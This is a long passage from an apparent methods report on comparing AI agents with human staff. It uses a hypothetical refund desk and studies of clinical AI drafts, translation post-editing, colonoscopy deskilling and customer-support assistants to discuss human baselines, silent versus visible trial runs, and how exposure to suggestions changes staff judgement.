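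Clinicians vary more in how they use drafts in live work. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital who sent 919 replies. The clinicians saw GPT-4's draft beside each patient's message and chose whether to start from it or from a blank reply. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they kept almost none of its text. Only 227 replies (25%) had at least a 10% match with the draft. The hospital could therefore calculate an acceptance rate of 58% or 25% from the same log, depending on whether it counted drafts that clinicians started from or drafts whose text they kept.

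The choice of overlap formula can matter even more. Among the 302 replies that started from a draft but kept little of it, the median overlap was 58% on one standard word-matching score and 1% on another.

When clinicians used the draft, the median overlap was 86%, compared with 16% for replies that started blank. Clinicians presumably chose the draft when it already suited them, and those who started blank had seen it too, so the difference doesn't measure how much the draft influenced their replies. Use varied by department, from 21% of replies in oncology to all 27 replies in orthopaedics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found lower use, 19.4%, among 75 health professionals in New York.

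### Mistakes that get sent

In a simulated exercise published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro, Handley and colleagues deliberately put mistakes into the drafts to see whether primary care doctors would catch them, which none of the studies above did. According to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*, most of the doctors missed critical mistakes, some with serious safety implications, and all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error.

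That last figure may be less bad than it sounds. A doctor with a 70% chance of catching each planted error has a 76% chance of missing at least one of four. A company that repeats the exercise should therefore report the share of faulty drafts that staff sent on, as well as the share of staff who sent at least one. In other settings, review catches many mistakes. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It also reports that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

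Fluent prose may make this harder. In an experiment by Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, 903 office workers reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site, although the aim was fewer requests. One group read a rough version, another read a version polished by AI, and a third read the polished version labeled "Early Draft".

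Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan, 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure of success, and 18% less willing to give criticism. With the label, willingness to criticise returned to normal, and the share who thought the document was highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%. Managers and older employees found the flaws about as often in either version.

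The company did this research itself and published it on its website. It reports relative differences but not the underlying detection rates, so it is hard to tell whether 22% is a large gap. A language model coded the written answers. The reviewers also thought they were reading a colleague's proposal, and a two-line refund email has less room for a hidden flaw than a proposal does. The result is still plausible, and it matters for agents because all their drafts are polished, so a clerk can't use clumsy writing as a warning that the agent misunderstood the request.

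### Post-edited translation

Translators were correcting machine output, which they call post-editing, for years before language models began drafting emails. Much of the research finds that post-edited translations are as good as human ones or better, but quality is usually measured by counting errors. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) asked whether post-edited texts differ in other ways.

Toral compared translations from scratch, machine output and post-edited machine output in three collections of news and subtitles, across five translation directions. Among other things, he measured lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In every comparison the human translations had the most variety, the post-edited versions less and the machine output the least. For English subtitles translated into German, for example, the machine output had 10.9%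 less variety than the human translation, and the post-edited version had 3.9% less. The sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in post-edited texts were also closer to those typical of the source language than the sequences in human translations were. Toral concludes that the translator improves the machine's text, but that the machine's "footprint" remains.

The data have flaws. Volunteers, not necessarily professionals, translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the post-editing. In one collection, the human translations came from Czech originals, while the machine translations came from other languages. But the pattern recurred across collections with different weaknesses, which makes it more credible.

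The subtitles also show that an edit rate can miss differences in vocabulary. Neural translation output needed fewer corrections than output from the older statistical systems, but after editing it had less lexical variety. Translators had little reason to replace a common word that was correct, even if they would have chosen a different one themselves.

If the machine's wording survives in the corrected text, scoring the machine against that text inflates its score. Toral didn't test this, but in the parsing experiment the advantage was about four points. The advantage could be much larger for free text, because two good replies share so few words. Suppose a clerk lightly edits agent A's kettle email and the shop scores both agents against the edited version. Agent B wrote "You'll have £8 back by Friday, and please keep the kettle." Agent A scores 97.5% despite its mistake, and agent B scores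 close to zero even though its answer is right.

The translation edit rate depends by design on the output the translator was given. It is useful for measuring how much work the translator did on that output, but it does not compare the output with what the translator would have written alone.

### Measures that help

The surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study took 52 seconds on average to write an answer and 28 seconds to deal with a draft. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds on average, so the 110 they left unchanged must have taken about 21. The drafts were around 60 words long, so 21 seconds is enough to read the question and the draft once but leaves little time to look anything up. If a refund clerk approves a 60-word email in four seconds, the shop can safely conclude that the clerk didn't read it.

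A long review time is harder to interpret. Atlassian's reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished proposal than on the rough one but found fewer flaws. They read it 31% more slowly, which explains only part of the extra time. The polished version must also have been longer, so some of the time went on reading the additional text.

The shop should also count reading time when it works out how much time drafts save. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who used the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank reply. But they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34, and their total time was about the same, at 153 seconds compared with 157. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, also found that reading took longer with drafts, while replying took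 about as long as before.

The simplest improvement on edit distance is to separate changes of substance from changes of style. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) divides translation errors into those of content, such as omissions and distortions, and those of language, such as spelling and awkward phrasing. At the refund desk, an edit to the amount, the deadline or the returns condition would count separately from an edit to the greeting.

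Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, show how to classify edits in real records. They studied 200 medical notes that software had drafted from recordings of appointments and clinicians had then corrected. A program marked every changed word, the researchers grouped the changes by sentence, and eight coders labelled each of the 713 groups. Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40% of the groups, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27%, and language and style in only 7%. One edit in their scheme changes an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to "500 mg", which has about the same edit distance as a change to someone's title.

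The coders agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57), so a shop can expect some disagreement over its own categories. A more serious limitation is that the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited. Sorting edits by type shows which mistakes staff notice. If edits to refund amounts become rarer during a visible run, the agent may have improved or the clerks may have stopped checking.

Asking staff how much editing a draft needs has a similar weakness. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages and thought the drafts from two hospital-run models needed less editing than those from Epic, the health-record company. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness, so clinicians can expect to edit a draft less largely because its tone is pleasanter.

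The most informative comparison for a draft is a reply that someone wrote without seeing it. The comparison has to be of content, because almost any two replies differ in wording. Seegmiller and colleagues sorted sentences into eight themes, including empathy, questions about symptoms, and logistics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, clinicians' replies to the same message scored 0.62 for similarity on these themes and only 0.24 on detailed content. A refund desk could instead compare the outcome, the amount, the date and whether the customer must return the goods. It would also need to know how often two clerks differ on these items.

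Replies written from scratch can also reveal omissions in drafts, which don't appear in an edit log unless somebody notices them. In Seegmiller and colleagues' data, clinicians asked the patient about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. Models with no special instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and offered an assessment in 89%. A refund agent might similarly award £8 for a kettle's cracked lid without asking for a photograph. A clerk writing the reply from scratch would probably ask for one, but a clerk reading the draft would find nothing to correct.

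## Which human baseline the agent is judged against, and how exposure changes it

The human baseline is the human performance against which the shop judges the agent. One possible baseline is the reply a clerk writes without seeing the agent's draft. There are at least three others, and an agent can do better than one and worse than another.

### Four baselines and the decisions they fit

The unaided worker during the run is the clerk who handles this month's requests without seeing the agent's output, though some clerks may consult a chatbot of their own. The pre-agent record is how well the clerks did before the agent arrived. The assisted worker is the clerk who sees the agent's suggestions. The best available worker is the most accurate person the shop could assign to a request.

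In the earlier silent run, a supervisor found that the clerks were right on 750 of 1,000 requests and the agent on 700. Suppose the vendor improves the agent so that it now gets 780 right, and the supervisor scores all four baselines in the same way.

| Human baseline | Right per 1,000 | Agent alone (780) | Decision it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided clerks during the run | 750 | 30 better | Whether to replace clerks who would otherwise work alone |
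| The clerks' pre-agent record | 790 | 10 worse | Whether the desk is doing better than before the project |
| Clerks assisted by the agent | 820 | 40 worse | Whether to let the agent act alone or keep it as an assistant |
| The most accurate clerk | 870 | 90 worse | Which requests to send to a specialist |

If the shop is deciding whether to show suggestions at all, the relevant comparison is between the 820 answers clerks get right with suggestions and the 750 they get right without them. The agent's own score of 780 doesn't bear on that decision. The clerks' gain is a reason to show them suggestions, not a reason to replace them, because the agent by itself would give 40 fewer right answers than clerks who see its suggestions.

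If an assisted clerk spends four minutes on a request, at £30 an hour, the clerks cost £2,000 per 1,000 requests. They prevent 40 mistakes in those requests, so they save the shop money only if a mistake costs it more than £50. At the £40 used earlier, the shop would save money by letting the agent act alone, even though it is less accurate.

Assisted staff don't always perform best. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) cites an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of people alone or AI alone. The desk described earlier, where clerks copied suggestions regardless of merit, is an example.

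A randomised experiment in live work can settle whether to assist staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes one at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, whose chat staff deal with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. The company gave randomly selected staff an assistant that identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution. These staff identified problems faster, finished chats sooner and got higher customer ratings. The experiment is close to what the refund desk would need to decide whether to show suggestions, but it doesn't show how the assistant would have done without the staff.

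The best available worker is the hardest baseline to measure, because a top score is partly luck. Suppose 20 clerks are equally good, each right 75% of the time, and a supervisor marks 50 requests from each. The highest scorer will typically get about 86%. The shop can correct for this by marking a fresh batch from that clerk. Even if a score of 870 reflects real skill, it is a fair comparison only for as many requests as that clerk has time to handle.

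The clerks may have dropped from 790 before the agent to 750 during the run because the requests became harder or the policy changed. The clerks themselves may also have changed, if they had already been working with the agent's suggestions on other requests. A silent run with staff who have never seen the agent rules out this effect of earlier exposure. Many companies instead return to a silent comparison after a visible run, for example when a new version of the agent arrives, and hope that hiding the output will restore the old baseline.

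### What staff learn from suggestions

The best evidence that staff learn from suggestions comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 chat-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gradually gave many of them an assistant, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

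Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. With the assistant, workers two months into the job did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months. The most skilled workers' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the assistant's advice distracted these workers, or that following it was easier than thinking of something better.

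Those results are for assisted workers. To find out what workers had learned, the researchers needed to see them work without the assistant. In ordinary hours, the assistant made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, but those chats are a poor test because it had too little training data for them. The researchers instead used outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and in one case happened because an engineer crashed the system with a load test.

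During outages, workers still finished chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, and the gain grew with exposure. Workers were not much faster during outages one month after getting the assistant, but they were after three months. The improvement appeared in workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months of access.

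This is reasonable evidence of learning, with two weaknesses. The only outcome measured for individual chats was their length, so workers may have become quicker without solving more problems. Outages were also rare and didn't happen at random. The estimated reduction in chat length was 15% to 25% during outages, compared with 10% to 15% in normal operation. Workers are unlikely to be faster without the assistant than with it, so the outage chats probably differed in other ways, which makes the size of the gain less convincing than its growth over time.

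Suppose the refund agent points clerks to a clause in the returns policy that many of them had forgotten, and after three months they apply it without help. If the shop then hides the suggestions and measures the clerks' unaided work, they score higher than they would have before the agent arrived. The agent's lead over them shrinks because they learned from its suggestions.

Learning probably depends on how people use the suggestions. In an experiment reported in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. About 27% gave the model the whole job and accepted its output with few or no changes. The researchers conclude that this group gained neither knowledge of the field nor skill with AI, while the 14% who used the model only for selected subtasks deepened their expertise. The experiment covered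 only one task, so these conclusions are more tentative than the counts.

Feedback may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. The support workers who learned were the ones who followed suggestions most, but following a suggestion meant sending it, or typing something very similar, and then seeing how the customer reacted. The consultants who handed over the task got no such feedback. A refund clerk who clicks "Confirm" and never hears from the customer again is probably more like the consultants.

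### Whether unaided skill declines

The evidence for the opposite effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

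Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it in the same weeks. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with the tool in place.

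The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms hardly changed the drop. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

Examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%. This was 2.9 points higher than the rate for unaided examinations in the same weeks, so the tool appears to help. But it was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own rate before the tool arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they show how the choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI also made doctors less effective on their unaided cases in earlier randomised trials. If so, those trials overstated what the tool adds to ordinary care.

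That argument depends on whether the AI caused the fall, and the study can't establish this because it compared the periods before and after without randomisation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The mix of patients therefore changed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The centres didn't record the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

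The doctors were also doing far more examinations in the same three months, so they may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if part of their earlier success was luck. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also cautions against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the season as another possible explanation.

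*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to a replication, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

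| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. Their detection rate of 36.3% afterwards isn't clear evidence of lasting learning, because the patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms, and no significant gain remained after adjustment for such differences. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase.

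Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A loss might therefore fade once people stop using the tool. Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill, so a lapse of attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was looking for polyps, and that habit could well disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

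A third study makes this explanation less certain. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Like the Polish doctors, these doctors were still using AI on other patients, but their unaided work didn't suffer. However, ordinary gains in experience over three years could hide a modest loss of skill.

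The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The tool also hadn't changed their results while they were using it, so it may have had little effect on their habits. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence inconsistent, which is fair, because one observational study found a sizeable loss in people who alternated between aided and unaided work, and two later studies with different designs didn't.

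Applying these findings to a refund desk is an extrapolation. Choosing a refund mostly takes knowledge of the policy, whereas spotting a growth on a moving image takes sustained attention. The support workers are therefore the closer comparison, and they seem to have improved. But some of a clerk's work also takes attention, such as noticing that a customer has already had a refund for the same item. If the agent usually flags earlier refunds, clerks may stop looking for them, and could get better at applying the policy but worse at checking the order history.

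### Whether staff come to answer alike

People who see the same suggestion on the same case tend to give the same answer, as with the cancer doctors' replies and the crowd workers' labels described earlier. Staff who work with one agent for months may also become more alike in general, and this effect could last longer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the support chats of the most and least skilled workers, using a similarity score that runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. The score stayed at 0.55 among workers without the assistant and rose to 0.61 among workers with it. That rise covered half the distance to 0.67, the similarity between a highly skilled worker's own chats before and after the assistant arrived. The less skilled workers' writing changed more than that of the top performers, whose chats the assistant had learned from.

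The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the topics customers raise also affect the text. They compared workers with and without access, not chats with and without suggestions, so the score can't show whether workers also wrote more alike when no suggestion appeared.

If it does carry over, convergence affects two of the baselines. It can lower the best available worker baseline, since the top performers in this study followed more suggestions over time even though their quality slipped slightly. It also makes agreement between unaided clerks a weaker reference point. Suppose the agent always proposes store credit for cracked lids, the policy calls for a partial refund, and such claims are 5% of requests. Clerks who have picked up the agent's rule will all make the same mistake on these claims, so they will agree with one another and with the agent. If a company checked the agent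 against three of these clerks working without suggestions, all three would support the agent's wrong answer.

Convergence can be a benefit, since customers with the same complaint should get the same refund. But it only helps if staff converge on the right answer, and judging that takes a supervisor who hasn't picked up the same habits.

### Carryover to hidden cases and to colleagues

During a visible run, many companies hide the agent's output on a random share of requests and treat the clerks' answers to those requests as the unaided baseline. Clerks' experience with the agent's output on other requests can change these answers, an effect called carryover.

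Suppose clerks' blind agreement with an agent was 60% before they had seen any of its suggestions, and their agreement is now 80% when suggestions are visible. If the clerks have picked up some of the agent's habits, they might match it on 66% of the requests where its suggestions are hidden. Comparing the two current figures would put the agent's influence at 14 percentage points, when it is really 20. Assuming no clerk abandons an answer they already shared with the agent, the calculated adoption rate would be 0.14 / 0.34, or 41%, when the rate among clerks new to the agent was 50%. The team would also report 66% as blind agreement, although part of that figure comes from the agent's influence.

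Exposure to the agent can bias the accuracy comparison in either direction. Clerks who have learned from a good agent do better on requests where its suggestions are hidden, so the suggestions look less useful than they are. Clerks who have stopped checking do worse on those requests, so the suggestions look more useful than they are. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this second effect occurred in the colonoscopy trials.

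Carryover doesn't require people to have seen any output. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected computer support. A clerk who knows that an agent is checking the same requests may rely on it to check the order history, even in a run that hides all its answers.

Exposure can also spread between colleagues. At the software company, managers put members of the same team into different training sessions so that enough people stayed on duty. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from about 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. A worker still waiting for access could have learned a useful phrase or fix from a colleague who had it, and any such gain would make the assistant's measured effect too small.

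The evidence on whether the assistant also affected workers without access is mixed. Their similarity score stayed stable, which suggests that the assistant's way of writing didn't spread much. The researchers also estimated the effect from the date a worker's team began using the assistant, in case managers had chosen particularly strong or weak workers to go first. This gave a gain of 0.55 resolved chats an hour, compared with 0.30 in the main analysis. The gain would also be larger if colleagues without access were benefiting, but the effects on chat length and chats per hour were nearly the same in both analyses, which is evidence against this.

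Refund clerks may talk to each other more than support workers, who handle their chats alone. If a clerk who sees the agent's suggestions tells a colleague that "it always gives store credit for lids", the colleague's answers are no longer entirely unaided. This is one reason to randomise by team instead of by person.

### What a baseline from before the agent can fix

A shop can avoid all of these effects by measuring its clerks before any of them has seen the agent, when they can't yet have learned from it, grown careless because of it or heard about it from a colleague. The measurement requires a sample of requests, the clerks' answers and a supervisor's verdict on each answer.

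The sample remains useful when a new version of the agent arrives, because the shop can run that version on the same requests and compare its answers with ones that no agent influenced. This comparison has the usual limits of a replay, and the agent may have learned from those answers. The supervisor should grade the clerks' answers when the sample is collected, because a supervisor who grades them a year later, after months of reading the agent's suggestions, may apply the agent's standards to them.

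The old sample can't keep everything else constant, because staff gain experience, for example. At the software company, workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour and workers who never got it resolved 1.7, a difference of 47%. But the workers who got it had been resolving 2.0 beforehand, so they improved by 25%. Part of that gain would have come anyway, because new workers without the assistant went from 1.8 chats an hour to about 2.5 in their first eight to ten months. After adjusting for the calendar month, the individual worker and time in the job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 15%.

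A change in case mix can also lower the clerks' accuracy. Suppose clerks are right on 85% of ordinary returns and 65% of claims for damaged goods. If damaged goods make up 30% of requests in the pre-agent record, the clerks get 790 of 1,000 right. If the run takes place after Christmas and damaged goods make up half, they get 750 right. This drop of 40 equals the whole gap in the table above between the pre-agent record and the unaided clerks, even though no clerk has become worse at either kind of request.

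The shop can correct for this by applying the old accuracy rate for each kind of request to the new mix. The correction works only for differences that the shop recorded, and the Polish centres' missing reasons for examination cause the same problem. It also needs enough requests of each kind. Even with 1,000 requests in each period, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly four percentage points between the overall accuracy rates, and the margin of error for a single kind of request is wider.

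A change of policy is harder to correct for. Suppose the shop decides in the spring that customers may keep cheap items that arrive damaged. A clerk who asked a customer to return a damaged kettle was right in February but would be wrong in April, so reweighting the February results can't show how accurate clerks would be under the new policy. The shop can leave the affected requests out of the comparison, but those are often the ones on which it most wants to compare the agent with the clerks. The baseline for those requests can come only from clerks who work under the new policy and haven't seen the agent's suggestions, and by then the shop may have no such clerks left.

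## What a silent run misses, and the case for showing suggestions

Companies that want an independent human baseline usually start with a silent run, and some people consider it the only sound way to test an agent. Others object that staff will eventually work with the agent, so hiding its suggestions tests a situation that will never arise.

### The argument for silence

The argument has three premises:

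1. To find out how an agent compares with staff, a company needs answers from staff that the agent has not influenced.
2. Suggestions influence people who see them before deciding.
3. Only a silent run keeps the suggestions from staff until they have decided.

If all three hold, only a silent run compares the agent with independent human judgement.

The experiments on labels and drafts leave little doubt that suggestions influence people. Comparing the agent with staff therefore requires answers from staff who haven't seen its suggestions, but measuring the agent's accuracy does not. A supervisor who judges 1,000 requests without seeing anyone's answers would find the agent right on 700 of them whether or not the clerks had seen its suggestions. A visible run would, however, distort the clerks' score, which is 750 when they work alone.

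The claim that only a silent run will do is weaker. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for a model that estimates the risk that a child in a 42-bed intensive care unit in Toronto will deteriorate. An evaluator scans a code at the bedside, places the patient in a broad risk category, and only then uncovers the model's risk curve. The evaluator can drag the latest point on the curve to a level they find more sensible and write down why. The team can compare the evaluator's estimates before and after the reveal to measure how much the model changed them. The trial stays silent for patients because the evaluators are trainees who have no responsibility for the children's care while they take part. So a person can give an independent answer and still see the agent's output a minute later. The next section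 covers this procedure, called commit-then-reveal.

A silent run also leaves some of the agent's answers untested, because nobody acts on them. If the agent would refuse a refund and the clerk pays it, the shop never learns whether the customer would have accepted the refusal. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in medicine. Software that looks for structural heart disease in ECGs, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity, can be checked only on patients who also had an expensive heart scan. Its results on those patients may not hold for everyone with an ECG, because the disease isn't equally common in the two groups.

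Silent runs are also a poorer test of agents that work in several steps. Suppose the refund agent would begin by asking the customer for a photograph of the kettle. In a silent run the customer never gets the question, so the agent never gets the photograph, and reviewers can compare only the agent's first step with the clerk's. A silent run therefore tests an agent best on requests it can settle without asking any questions.

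Joshi and colleagues also question how much of the Toronto kidney trial had to be done live. They argue that reviewing the differences between the old and new patients beforehand could have saved time and resources. That may be true, but the difference that mattered was the file format, and a review would have caught it only if someone had thought to check it.

### The argument for showing suggestions

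The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A test should reproduce the conditions in which the company will use the agent.
2. Staff will use the agent with its suggestions in front of them.
3. A visible run reproduces those conditions, and a silent run doesn't.

On this view, the visible run is the valid test.

Joshi and colleagues give the best reason to care about the conditions in which an AI tool is used. They treat the tool as an intervention, like a drug. Its predictions help patients only if they change what clinicians do and those changes lead to better outcomes. At Penda Health, clinicians often disregarded good advice, and a silent run would have missed this because it doesn't show staff the advice.

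The premise about how staff will use the agent holds for a shop that plans to keep its clerks and give them suggestions. It fails for a shop that uses the visible run to decide whether the agent can work alone, because the clerk's judgement was part of the test and the agent will work without it after passing. The previous section's rule of matching the baseline to the decision applies here too.

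A visible run also reproduces working conditions only roughly. In the first weeks, the suggestions are new and managers are watching. Joshi and colleagues warn that predictions may be available only in hospital units whose staff have been taught about the AI, which makes those units a biased sample. A shop that starts with its most enthusiastic team will also get a biased sample.

The larger difficulty with the argument for a visible run is that such a run can't show what the clerks would have done without the suggestions. Joshi and colleagues recommend randomised trials where possible, with silent trials as a step towards them. Their reasoning supports going further than a visible run, to an experiment in which some requests or clerks get suggestions and others don't.

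People who favour visible runs also argue that staff correct the agent and get used to it, and that the company avoids paying for the same work twice.

A silent run also produces useful corrections. Every request on which the clerk and the agent differ is a possible correction, and these include agent mistakes that a clerk would have accepted after seeing the suggestion. But a silent log doesn't record why the clerk and the agent differed. In the intensive care protocol, evaluators give reasons by annotating the model's curve, and the team plans to use the notes to find out which complications the model tends to miss. A shop could collect reasons by having a clerk explain 100 disagreements after the run. In either kind of run, someone has to check that the clerk was right before the vendor trains the agent on the correction.

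Familiarity is harder to assess, because a clerk who is used to the agent isn't necessarily better at judging it. Training can provide some familiarity. *Experience of mammography AI in a UK screening centre*, by Lip, Philip and colleagues, reports that before an evaluation of AI in breast screening in north-east Scotland, staff attended demonstrations, web-based training with a short assessment, and a day on which researchers went through earlier results. But demonstrations can't teach clerks which of the agent's suggestions to doubt. For that they need practice on cases with known answers, which a shop can take from old requests while keeping the live run silent.

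The complaint about double work is the strongest of the three, and the Scottish evaluation, GEMINI, is an example. Two people read each mammogram in British breast screening, and colleagues settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. In GEMINI, software called Mia also read the mammograms, but the two readers never saw its opinion. The researchers could then work out what would have happened if Mia had replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both saw nothing suspicious. University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* puts the potential reduction in workload at more than 30%. But the published plan in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) states that the site would only measure this reduction, not benefit from it. Staff had more work, because GEMINI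 added a review described below.

During a silent run, the refund desk could lose the time that suggestions would have saved. If a clerk spends four minutes on a request and a suggestion would cut that by a quarter, the lost time costs £500 per 1,000 requests at £30 an hour. The saving isn't certain, since the Dutch clinicians who used drafts took about as long in total as those who didn't. If it is real, the shop is paying that amount for an independent baseline, and it can limit the total by ending the silent run once the sample is large enough.

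### Staff who know they are being compared

A silent run can still give a distorted baseline if clerks work differently because they know about it. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where experimenters varied the lighting in the 1920s. The economists Steven Levitt and John List later recovered the original data and found that the textbook account, in which output rose whichever way the lighting changed, was largely fiction, though they saw hints of a subtler effect. The lighting experiments are therefore poor evidence for an effect of any particular size, but they don't rule one out.

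Rivalry with a machine gives people a more specific reason to try harder. The John Henry effect is named after the railway worker of American folklore who beat a steam drill and died from the effort. The term comes from a schools experiment around 1970 in which private contractors taught some of the pupils. Teachers in the comparison group had reason to fear for their jobs and seemed to make an unusual effort. Clerks in a silent run have much the same reason to fear for their jobs.

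*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a brain-imaging trial protocol, notes that clinicians who work alongside AI may feel pressure to beat it or may rely on it too much. Both reactions are possible at the refund desk, and they bias the result in opposite directions. If rivalry raises the clerks' score from 750 to 770, an agent that gets 780 right leads by 10 instead of 30, and the shop may reject an agent that would have done better than its clerks normally do. If the clerks assume the shop has already decided to replace them and their score falls to 730, the agent's lead grows to 50.

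The aneurysm study dealt with awareness by giving some radiologists a sham AI as a placebo, so that nobody knew whether the advice on the screen was real. That method can compare real suggestions with fake ones, but it doesn't suit a silent run, which shows no suggestions at all. The shop's best check is the record from before it announced the run, adjusted for the mix of requests. If the clerks' accuracy on damaged goods jumps in the week of the announcement and drifts back over the next two months, the later weeks are the better baseline. A longer run also helps, because few people can keep up the extra effort of competing with a machine for half a year.

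Staff may also work differently when they know the agent has replaced a colleague's check. The GEMINI plan describes replacing the second reader as something the researchers could simulate exactly, since they had every reader's opinion and Mia's. The arithmetic is exact, but the first readers in the study knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. In the simulated system, often no second person would look, and the first reader would know that. They might read more carefully, or they might detect less, as doctors who expected computer support did in the breast-screening study mentioned earlier. A silent run can't show which, because it records how people work under the old arrangement. The same applies to the refund clerk if the agent is going to take over a colleague's double-checking of large refunds.

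The choice of participants can also affect the baseline. The intensive care trial recruits volunteers at a town hall meeting and compensates them, and people who volunteer to test a model may be more careful or more interested than their colleagues. A company that can include its whole refund desk in the silent run avoids this problem.

### Staff with AI tools of their own

A clerk in a silent run doesn't see the agent's answer but may still paste the customer's message into a chatbot. If the chatbot and the agent run on similar models, the clerk's supposedly unaided answer leans towards the agent's. Suppose clerks working alone match the agent on 60% of requests, but on a quarter of requests they consult a chatbot and then match the agent 80% of the time. The measured blind agreement would be 65%, and the extra five points would look like evidence that the agent is good.

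Crowdsourcing researchers noticed this problem early, because their workers are anonymous and paid by the task. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task. That figure is a poor guide to a refund desk, because summarising is the task chatbots do most readily and clerks are employees with colleagues nearby. The tools and people's habits have also changed since 2023, so a company has to find out its own figure.

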